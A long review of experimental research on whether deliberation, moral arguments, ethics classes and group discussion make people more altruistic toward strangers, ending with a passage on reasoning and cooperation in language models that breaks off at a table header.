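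Suppose a woman values $20 for the charity as much as $10 for herself, and considers a 50% chance of $20 for the charity as good as a certain $10 for it. By her own standards, that chance is worth as much as $5 for herself. Yet if the alternative is $4 for herself, she takes the $4 because the charity might get nothing. She doesn't mind the same odds when her own payment is the risky one.

This design depends on estimating the exchange rate accurately. If people are more selfish than the first step suggests, they will undervalue the charity's lottery and overvalue their own even without making excuses. *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2020) found a similar pattern when the odds were unknown. The pattern therefore isn't confined to one experiment, but an inaccurate exchange rate could still contribute to it.

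These studies show that people use uncertainty selectively when it lets them keep money. They only suggest that deliberation helps people do this, because the experimenters varied the available excuses, not how long or hard people thought. Using an excuse may take no longer than simply taking the money. In Teoh and Hutcherson's experiments, dictators under time pressure also chose without checking the other person's payoff, and they could use the time limit as an excuse.

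*Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer, 2012) varied how much time people had to report a private die roll, with higher numbers earning more money. Hurried people lied. People with more time appeared honest if they had seen only one roll, but still lied somewhat if they had seen extra rolls and could pretend that a higher one was the roll that counted. This suggested that extra time makes people honest unless they have an excuse, but each experiment had only 72 participants. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the single-roll experiment twice with several times as many people, and time pressure did not increase lying in either case.

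## Reflection and impartial concern for strangers

Economic games mostly measure how much people give to an anonymous stranger, but thinking may also change whom they choose to help.

### Empathy against reasoning

The psychologists Paul Bloom and Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argue that reasoning widens people's concern for others while empathy narrows it. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) summarise the case in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. Empathy, meaning sharing another person's feelings, comes more easily for relatives, for people like oneself and for a single person with a name and a face. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. Someone guided by empathy will therefore often neglect people whom their money would help more.

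Greene co-wrote the 2012 paper behind the social heuristics hypothesis, and his argument about strangers begins from a similar idea. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) describes Greene's comparison of the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick but inflexible, so Greene trusts them only in the kinds of situation that shaped them. For most of human history nobody could help a person 5,000 miles away, so decisions about helping distant strangers call for manual mode, or deliberate thinking. Greene can consistently hold both that thinking makes people give less in a one-shot game and that it makes them fairer in choosing whom to help.

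Critics reply that reasoning can help a donor work out where her money would do the most good but can't make her care. Law and colleagues argue that empathy strongly affects whether people give at all, and that its narrowness comes from people's attention, beliefs and motives, which can change. They add that reasoning is biased too, since people reason in favour of their own side or nation.

If Bloom, Greene and Singer are right, prompting people to think should lead them to shift their help towards those who need it most, but if their critics are right, it may weaken sympathy for one person without creating any for others.

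### One child or many

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this in *Sympathy and callousness* using the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics. In their first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 each for an unrelated survey and then read an appeal from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her, while others read figures about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Before the appeal, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

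Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. With the lesson, they gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson made donations to the two appeals almost equal, nearly entirely by reducing what people gave to Rokia. In another study, adding the statistics to Rokia's appeal cut donations from $2.38 to $1.43.

Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint that giving "more" to one child meant giving too much, so Small and colleagues reworded it for some of them to describe giving "less" to statistical victims. The wording made no significant difference, though with 99 participants the study could have missed a modest one.

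The lesson and the statistics also gave people new information. Someone who reads about millions of hungry people may decide that giving $5 is hopeless, so the last study, with 165 people, changed only their state of mind. Half did arithmetic before reading the appeal, and the other half answered questions such as what the word "baby" made them feel. The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19, while the other group gave her $2.34. Both groups gave about $1.50 to statistical victims.

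The study had no neutral group, so it can't show by itself whether arithmetic lowered donations or feelings raised them. But $2.34 is close to what people in the earlier studies gave Rokia without any prompt, which suggests that arithmetic lowered donations. Arithmetic is a poor stand-in for reflection, though, because working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds doesn't give people a reason to care less about a hungry child.

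Small and colleagues concluded that insight "seems to breed callousness" in this situation. They also expected thought to have the opposite effect when people initially feel little sympathy, for instance towards foreigners. As partial support, they cite an experiment on subsidies for AIDS drugs. Liberals given a distracting task were less willing to help patients they blamed for their illness, but those who could think freely helped them as readily as other patients.

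The larger problem is that the identifiable victim effect may not be reliable. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, ran a preregistered replication and found no effect, so there was no bias for reflection to correct. Whether the victim was identified accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original study, but at most 0.3% in the replication. However, the replication used hypothetical donations, and people may respond differently with real money in front of them.

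Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans. They too found that participants were no more willing to help one identified victim than one unidentified one. But participants did favour members of their own group, and empathic emotion contributed to this. This favouritism fits Bloom's complaint about empathy better than the identifiable victim effect does, although the experiment didn't test whether thinking would reduce it.

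A related bias did appear in two experiments in *Thinking, good and bad* (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2022), with 245 students in Israel and 655 people, mostly students, in Sweden. Participants read about either one three-year-old with cancer or eight, and said how much of a possible raffle prize they would donate. Some were first told to think carefully and rely only on rational considerations. Others rated how much their empathy, the number of children and two further considerations should count. The table combines these two groups.

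| Appeal | Share of prize donated without a prompt | Share donated after a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, one child | 65% | 47% |
| Israel, eight children | 39% | 52% |
| Sweden, one child | 52% | 45% |
| Sweden, eight children | 49% | 53% |

Of these four changes, only the fall in donations to the single child in Israel was statistically significant. Moche and colleagues conclude that thinking lowers people's overall willingness to help. Their averages don't support that well, because the rise in donations to the eight children offset most of the fall for the single child. Across both appeals, average donations fell from 52% to 49% in Israel and from 50% to 49% in Sweden. Thinking may have shifted concern from the single child to the group more than it reduced concern overall, though the evidence that donations to the group rose is weak.

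Even so, donors who give similar amounts to one child and to eight are not being impartial, because someone who gave every child's life equal weight would normally have more reason to help eight. The prompts didn't reliably lead people to prefer helping eight, even when they included the number of children.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance is a more specific way to make people think. The philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a test of fairness, in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own position in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned it into a short exercise. Participants first say what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, and then make the real decision as themselves. A control group makes the same decision without doing the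 exercise first.

In one decision, according to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), Americans chose between giving $200 to an Indian charity that could cure two people of blindness and an American charity that could cure one. The Ladders reports that the researchers picked one participant at random and sent $200 to the charity that person had chosen. People who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the more effective charity. The exercise also made people more likely to choose to save the greater number in a medical dilemma and in one about driverless cars.

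Behind the veil, even a selfish person has reason to favour the Indian charity. If she is equally likely to be any of the three blind people, a donation to India gives her a two-in-three chance of being cured, and a donation to America only one in three. She weighs the three strangers equally because she imagines that she could be any of them. After the exercise she no longer has a personal stake, but many people still act on what they decided behind the veil.

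They might do so only to be consistent, or because the exercise made them think about probabilities. Huang and colleagues report that neither anchoring on an earlier answer, nor probabilistic reasoning, nor ordinary perspective-taking can explain the effects. This makes the veil experiments some of the best evidence that a particular kind of reasoning can make choices more impartial. But the experimenters supplied that reasoning, and people left to think for the same length of time might never ask themselves what they would want if they could be any of the three.

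In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that the findings support consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. This is doubtful, because the equal odds favour whichever option helps the most people. Rawls rejected such odds and thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) tested both Rawls's version of the veil and one with equal odds, using dilemmas about driverless cars. The veil affected people's choices, but its effect seemed to depend on the order in which they learned the facts.

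The exercise can also counter self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked 414 and 1,276 people in two preregistered studies who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants opposed giving priority to younger patients, but supported it when they considered which policy they would prefer without knowing their own age. It's debatable whether favouring the young is impartial, since it gives weight to the years a patient has left and not just to each life, but supporting it went against the older participants' own interests.

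People who reason from behind a veil of ignorance can still disagree. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) had dictators make 36 choices in which they could pay ten tokens to raise or lower another player's income. Before learning whether they would be the dictator or the recipient, some participants said which option they found morally right in each case. Those participants later gave up 71 tokens on average, compared with 37 for the others.

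But they gave up the tokens for different reasons. Of these dictators, 47% said they favoured a larger total, 18% wanted to narrow the gap between the players, 18% put the poorer player first and 14% thought it right to keep the money. As people acted more on such opinions, their choices became about a third more spread out. All the views except the selfish one are impartial between the two players, but they imply different choices.

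Some of the extra sacrifice was also not altruistic, since an egalitarian dictator might pay ten tokens to cut a richer player's income by 84. The main comparison included only 39 dictators who had stated their opinions. They saw those opinions on the screen as they chose, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. However, Kurschilgen found similar effects among people who had also learned how selfishly earlier dictators behaved.

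### Effective altruists and organ donors

Researchers have also studied impartial concern in people who have an unusual amount of it. Law and colleagues recruited 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. They compared this group with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, nearly always a kidney, and with 176 members of the public. Effective altruists reported giving 15.6% of their income to charity, organ donors 10.5% and members of the public 3.7%.

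The two altruistic groups had different strengths. Effective altruists scored higher than the controls on the Cognitive Reflection Test, on a set of harder reasoning problems and on enjoyment of thinking. They were worse than the controls at recognising emotions in written statements but did not otherwise differ significantly from them in empathy. Organ donors reported more concern for people in distress than either of the other groups and were more aware of their own emotions. They scored below the controls on the Cognitive Reflection Test but above them on the harder problems.

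So people can make a large sacrifice for a stranger without being unusually inclined to check their first answers to trick questions. This counts against the strong claim that impartial concern depends on cognitive reflection. The donors may still have thought carefully about giving a kidney, since the Cognitive Reflection Test measures a general habit rather than how long someone considered a particular decision.

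Law and colleagues then combined several measures into one score for empathy and another for reasoning, and tested whether each predicted impartial and effective helping while holding the other constant. They left the Cognitive Reflection Test out of the reasoning score because it fitted poorly with the other measures. The table lists the groups in which each score was significantly and positively associated with impartial and effective helping.

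| Outcome | Empathy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of people who help distant strangers effectively instead of someone close | Effective altruists | Effective altruists, controls |
| Giving up money so that others, close or distant, get more | Effective altruists, controls | None |
| Believing that distance shouldn't affect whom one helps | All three groups | Effective altruists |
| Believing that help should go where it does the most good | None | Effective altruists, organ donors |
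| Choosing effective charities over ineffective ones | Effective altruists, organ donors | Effective altruists, organ donors |

Empathy had no significant negative association with any outcome, which counts against the view that it generally narrows concern. But people with higher reasoning scores gave a smaller share of their income to charity, among both effective altruists and controls. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money, and that reasoning may have more influence on where people give than on how much.

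They also found that, among the controls, better reasoners cared more about effectiveness if they were high in empathy and less if they were low in it. This fits the idea that empathy supplies the aim and reasoning the means. But the analysis was exploratory, and with 21 regressions, a few significant results could arise by chance. Law and colleagues also cite a 2024 study, co-written by Bloom, in which people who had pledged part of their income to charity stood out for their emotional capacities as well as their reasoning.

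None of this shows that reflection causes altruism. Effective altruism presents itself as a movement for people who like evidence and argument, so it would attract good reasoners even if reasoning had no effect on anyone's concern for strangers. Members may also get better at reasoning problems by discussing similar ones with each other. The controls resembled the altruists in age, gender and nationality, but Law and colleagues did not match them on education, which could affect both test scores and attitudes to charity. The organ donors took the empathy tests after donating, and giving away a kidney may lead someone to see herself as compassionate.

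Studying a self-selected group can even create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose half of all people reason well, half are generous, and the two traits are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of the traits joins a movement, all the poor reasoners in it will be generous, but only half of the good reasoners will be. Reasoning will then seem to make members less generous. This might explain part of the negative association between reasoning and giving among effective altruists, but not the weaker association among the controls.

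To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to change how much people reason or empathise and then observe whom they help. Law and colleagues call for such experiments, in which people choose between someone close to them and a stranger in greater need.

### Sacrificing others and sacrificing oneself

Much of the evidence that reflection makes people more impartial comes from a different kind of choice, such as the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness and suffering they produce, favours pushing him, so psychologists call that answer "utilitarian". According to Simpson, there is considerable evidence that people who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test are more likely to give the utilitarian answer.

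Willingness to sacrifice one person for many is different from impartial beneficence, which means helping strangers as readily as people one is close to, even when that means giving something up. People can have either without the other. For example, someone who would push a man off a bridge to save several others may give nothing to famine relief. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, compared answers to such dilemmas with views about real-life questions, such as whether people should give much of their income to charities that save lives. People who were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater number were no more impartial on those questions. A correlation between cognitive reflection and willingness to push the man is therefore poor evidence that reflective people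 care more about strangers.

Dilemmas in which the person to be sacrificed is oneself come closer to measuring altruism. Earlier studies disagreed about whether more reflective people are more willing to make that sacrifice. Simpson used process dissociation, which compares people's answers when a sacrifice would do more good than harm with their answers when it wouldn't. This distinguishes people who would sacrifice themselves in both kinds of case, and so are altruistic but aren't weighing the outcomes, from those who give the utilitarian answer by sacrificing themselves only when it saves more people.

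People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to give more utilitarian answers, whether the victim was someone else or themselves. This held in three of Simpson's studies, two of them preregistered, and in a pooled sample of 1,418 people. In another study, participants' relationship to the people in danger affected utilitarian self-sacrifice less than it affected their general willingness to sacrifice themselves. Reflective people thus seem to favour the more impartial kind of self-sacrifice, at least in their judgements.

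In an experiment, Simpson also found that telling people to rely on reason increased both kinds of utilitarian answer. As with other instructions to use reason, though, participants may only have given the answers they thought a rational person would give. By contrast, in the experiment reported in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) found that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against harming others, but no more sensitive to consequences. The results may differ because people take an instruction to be rational as a hint to count lives, but think of rules when asked for their reasons.

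People can also easily say they would sacrifice themselves when nobody will ask them to. Simpson found some support for taking the answers seriously, since people who gave more utilitarian answers of either kind contributed more in a one-shot public goods game. But Gärtner and colleagues found that advising Swedish adults to rely on their brains made them less generous with real money.

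## Moral arguments, ethics teaching and group discussion

A moral argument may give people a reason to help that they had never considered, while ten more seconds to decide in a dictator game gives them nothing new to think about. In the best-known argument of this kind, Peter Singer says that people ought to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins their clothes. He argues that a child's life matters no less for being far away, so people who can save a distant child by giving up a luxury ought to do that too.

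### Arguments for giving

*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this argument on American adults. The text also tried to discount people's stronger urge to help nearby victims by attributing it to human evolution. Participants had a chance of winning $100 and said in advance how much of it they would give to a global poverty charity. Before deciding, some read the argument, some saw an appeal with a photograph of one needy child, some got both and some neither.

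| What people read first | Average gift out of $100 | Share who gave anything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 | 80.6% |
| Argument | $41.83 | 83.8% |
| Photograph appeal | $45.51 | 86.5% |
| Photograph appeal, then argument | $43.94 | 86.7% |
| Argument, then photograph appeal | $47.40 | 83.4% |

The argument raised gifts by about $6 and the photograph by about $10, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the statistics in the experiments with Rokia, the argument didn't reduce gifts when added to the photograph. But the evidence that the argument worked is fairly weak, because Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.07 for the argument, though a two-tailed version of their rank-based test would still have just reached significance.

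People who read the argument were no more likely than the others to say afterwards that they had a moral responsibility to help poor children. If the argument did increase their donations, it may have done so without changing their sense of moral responsibility.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had tried and failed several times to write an argument that raised donations. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments. People who read a story about a child helped by charity always gave more than a control group, by about $1 out of $10, while people who read an argument gave more in only some conditions.

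Schwitzgebel wondered whether he was bad at writing such arguments, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for an argument that worked without a story, a particular individual or vivid emotional content. Schwitzgebel's *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) describes the result. About 2,500 people each read one of 20 entries and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give away. The five entries with the highest average gifts went into a second round, in which about 335 new participants read each one and another 471 people read part of a school physics text. Average gifts ranged from $3.32 to $3.98 for the five arguments, compared with $2.58 for the physics text.

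In the winning entry, Singer and Matthew Lindauer point out that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, if they could afford it. Singer and Lindauer conclude that it is good to donate, because the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child. The argument requires much less than full impartiality, which may have helped it win. But it won only narrowly, and the five finalists didn't differ detectably.

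The second round used new participants, so luck in the first round can't explain why the finalists beat the physics text. But the finalists were the best few of about 90 entries, so the result shows that some arguments work, not that a typical one does. Promising an extra dollar also cost participants only 10 cents on average, because only one in ten received the bonus.

The researchers then tested all 90 arguments on about 9,000 people. Schwitzgebel's *What types of argument convince people* (2024), a first analysis of the results, reports that people gave $3.76 on average after arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 after the rest. Appeals to the reader's self-interest did worse than other arguments ($3.22 against $3.49), and arguments that answered objections also did worse, by a smaller margin. Appeals to luck, such as the point that nobody chooses where they are born, made almost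 no difference. Arguments using the veil of ignorance or similar thought experiments did no better than the rest, although the veil exercise had made people's choices more impartial when they worked through it themselves.

The researchers didn't vary the arguments' features independently, so an argument that mentioned children may have been persuasive for another reason. Appeals to equality had the largest apparent advantage in the first analysis, but only four arguments made them. The fuller analysis in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* lists the equivalence of persons among the features that predicted donations less well. The features it found most effective were mentioning children, describing the specific effects of a donation, and emphasising that a small sum can do a lot of good. If this analysis is right, the arguments' success owed little to the premise that everyone's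 interests count equally, which philosophers consider central.

*Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) gives a further reason to doubt that people were following the reasoning. In the first of its three preregistered experiments, a Singer-style argument, the results of a programme evaluation and a recipient's own story each raised donations to a programme that gives cash to the poor, and the story raised them most. In a later experiment, people who read figures showing that the programme was highly effective gave about as much as people who read figures showing that it barely helped. Someone who donates because of how much good the money does should care about that difference in effectiveness.

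All these experiments measured gifts that people promised soon after reading. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Want to Spark Charity?* (2020), Lindauer and his colleagues left lasting effects for further research.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

A university class gives students more time to consider an argument and a chance to dispute it. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an 11-minute film with factory-farm footage. The other students did the same with an article in which Singer argues that people should give to the poor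 instead of buying luxuries, and a film about hunger.

Eating less meat for the sake of animals counts as altruism, though changing one lunch is a small sacrifice. The researchers could measure it from receipts instead of relying on what students said about themselves. Before the study, all three researchers expected students' opinions to change, but only Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat.

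About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Many students seem to have cut down a little on meat, though hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

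The study found no effect on a second measure, the use of $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In both groups, only 10% of the students who used them bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. But two-thirds of the vouchers went unused, and the true difference could have been as large as about 6 percentage points in either direction, so this result doesn't contradict the receipts. A greater weakness of the study is that the assignment to groups was only partly random. In addition, all the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and their students may have followed their example rather than Rachels's reasoning.

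The charity group tests concern for other people more directly, and there the teaching may have backfired. Students who had read Singer's article were a quarter of a standard deviation less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the criticism, or they may have realised how much Singer was asking, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. In the second case, reflection would have made them less willing to sacrifice because they understood the sacrifice better. The study didn't record whether they gave anything to charity.

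The researchers repeated the meat class in 2019 with 730 students, this time mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports that the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. Only 113 of the students had used their campus cards to buy food. The share of their larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, but it didn't fall among 226 students who hadn't taken any of the courses. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian, which makes it less likely that students imitating their assistants explains the earlier result.

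About half the students saw the film at the start of their discussion. It made no detectable difference to their opinions, but may have affected what they ate:

| Students | Larger purchases with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article, discussion and film | 51% | 37% |
| Article and discussion only | 50% | 47% |
| Not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

Among students who hadn't seen the film, the fall in the share of larger purchases with meat could be due to chance. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues counted all purchases, including snacks and drinks, the share with meat fell from 30% to 25% in this group, which was just significant (p = 0.047). Argument and discussion alone probably reduced meat-eating somewhat, but the evidence is much stronger for the classes that saw factory-farm footage.

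The students' changed opinions also explain surprisingly little of what they did. After the class, 35% of the larger purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical contained meat, compared with 50% for those who didn't. Suppose that this whole gap of 15 percentage points was due to their opinions. The class changed the balance of opinion by 17 points, so it should have reduced meat purchases by

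0.17 × 15 ≈ 2.6 points.

The actual fall was about 9 points. A yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of what someone believes, so opinion may have contributed more. But some students probably already thought eating meat was wrong and only then acted on it, while others may have bought less meat because factory farms disgusted them. In the earlier study, too, opinions were only weakly correlated with purchases (−0.13).

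### Ethics professors

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) found no clear overall difference in behaviour between philosophers who specialise in ethics and other philosophers. It combined 17 comparisons, covering matters such as voting, answering students' emails, donating blood, phoning one's mother and leaving rubbish behind at conferences. Averaged over all 17, ethicists fell short of the expected standard 30.1% of the time and the others 31.0%, a difference well within chance.

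Some of these measures have little to do with altruism, and a few are questionable signs of good character. For instance, ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries, but students may have taken them. The measures of giving are more relevant. In the survey, 66% of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income to charity in the previous year, which was about the same as professors outside philosophy (63%) but more than other philosophers (42%). The researchers also promised half of the people they surveyed that they would donate $10 to charity for each reply. Ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the promise.

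The ethicists did differ from the other professors in their opinions. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014), the main report of the survey, covers replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields.

| Group | Say regularly eating mammals is morally bad | Ate a mammal at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
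| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have recently eaten them. They were more often strict vegetarians (27% ate no mammals, compared with 14% outside philosophy). A survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries produced much the same pattern, except that the ethicists there were clearly more likely to be vegetarians.

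In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) see these results as a challenge to the idea that moral reasoning has much influence on conduct. Alternatively, ethicists may have changed their habits as undergraduates, along with other philosophers who took the same courses. They may also behave much like their colleagues because most people take their standards of conduct from those around them. Comparing professions also does not show how the same people would have behaved without studying ethics.

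Studying ethics may make people better at excusing their own behavior. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2017), Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis argue that skilled reasoners can more easily build a respectable case for whatever they already want to believe. Moral philosophy gives them plenty of room to do this because few of its conclusions can be tested decisively. People playing dictator games use uncertainty as an excuse to keep money, and a philosopher could use a subtle distinction in the same way.

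In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgements, even when they were asked to reflect. In the earlier experiments, the order also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, as if they had chosen principles to fit the verdicts they had just given. These results show that expertise doesn't protect people from such influences, but they don't show that ethicists use arguments to avoid sacrifices.

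### Training in economics

Studying economics might have the opposite effect from studying ethics, because its simplest models assume that people pursue their own interests. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that economics students defected in about 60% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 39% for other students. But selfish people may be more inclined to study economics.

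To separate the two explanations, later researchers used university records of donations. Students at the University of Zurich decide each semester whether to give to two funds for fellow students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reported in 2003 that business students gave less than others even before their first lecture, and that their training didn't reduce their giving further. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose, using records from the University of Washington, found in 2011 that economics majors also gave less because less generous students chose the subject. But students in other majors became less likely to give after taking economics courses. Perhaps the courses changed economics majors less because they already thought like economists.

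In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two economics studies of student donations and two laboratory studies of honesty. Together, the studies suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

### Time to think and people to talk to

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether people need time to appreciate a good argument. Participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual, protected sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that this isn't wrong. The strong argument attributed people's disgust to evolution in a world without contraception. People who had to think for two minutes before answering found the act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak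 one. When people answered immediately, the quality of the argument made little difference.

If the result were reliable, it would suggest that reflection helps people respond to good reasons and not just any reasons. But preregistered replications by Herec and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on it. The story also describes an act that hurts nobody, so even a reliable result would be only indirect evidence of how people respond to an argument for helping strangers at their own expense.

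Group discussion exposes people to others' reasons, but also to social pressure. At the end of each class in the 2019 meat study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and the assistant thought this had encouraged others. Every class used the same article, so the differences must have come from the students, the teaching or the discussion.

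In experiments described in Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992), groups of five students behind a veil of ignorance had to discuss and agree on a principle of justice for distributing income. Their choice affected their pay. Hardly any groups chose Rawls's rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible. More than three-quarters chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

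Such agreement after a short discussion is impressive, but it isn't strong evidence that discussion makes people altruistic, because even a selfish person behind the veil has reason to want a guaranteed minimum. The harder test is whether discussion makes people support the common interest when they already know what they will lose by it.

A deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to such a test. In these events, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups and questions experts. Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues described the poll in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). Participants discussed whether towns should share tax revenue with their neighbours and whether to expand the local airport. Half started with revenue sharing and half with the airport, and everyone answered questions between the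 two sessions. The researchers could therefore compare people who had already discussed a topic with people who had only prepared for it.

Discussion made people considerably more favourable to sharing revenue, but hardly changed their views on the airport, which they had been arguing about for years. So discussion can move people from their own town's interest towards the region's, at least where they don't yet have firm opinions. But participants were answering a questionnaire, so they didn't have to give anything up to support a policy.

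### Changed judgements and changed behaviour

The studies that measured both words and actions don't show that moral reasoning changes what people say much more often than what they do.

| Comparison | Judgement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Singer-style argument or no appeal | No detectable difference in felt responsibility | $6 more out of $100 |
| Contest finalists or a physics text | More favourable attitudes to donating | About $1 more out of $10 |
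| First meat class or charity class | 14 points more called factory-farmed meat unethical | 7-point fall in purchases with meat, none in the charity class; no difference with vouchers |
| Second meat class, before and after | 17 points more called it unethical | 9-point fall in purchases with meat |
| Ethicists or other philosophers | 15 points more called eating mammals bad | No less likely to have just eaten one |

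Judgements differed in four of the five comparisons. Behaviour also differed in four, but not the same four. The table probably overstates how often reasoning succeeds, since researchers chose meat as a topic partly because they thought students' opinions and habits would be easy to change, and the contest organisers searched for arguments that worked.

The sacrifices were also small, and most of the evidence covers only a short period. In the first meat study, the effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who followed 215 students at another Californian college for an academic year. After a talk on the climate and health effects of meat, the share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but it had returned to roughly its original level by the end of the year.

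## Reasoning and cooperation in language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Many can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can often turn this reasoning off or change its length. This makes it easy to repeat the human experiments on models. Researchers also lose no responses to missed deadlines, and they can ask a model the same question a hundred times without earlier attempts affecting its answers. Of the four kinds of reflection in people, deliberation is the closest to this written reasoning.

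### Experiments on the models of 2024 and 2025

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, borrowed the title of Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 paper and asked whether its finding holds for AI. They began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers without a separate reasoning stage. In a four-person public goods game, it had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, in a little under 40% when it first had to write five or six steps of reasoning, and in 33% when it had to write 15.

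In another version, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut contributions by 57.7%, though asking a model to think again may also imply that its first answer was wrong.

One of GPT-4o's five-step plans ended with accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest.

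Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five companies, running 100 trials of each game. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The other comparisons used separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
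|---|---|---|---|
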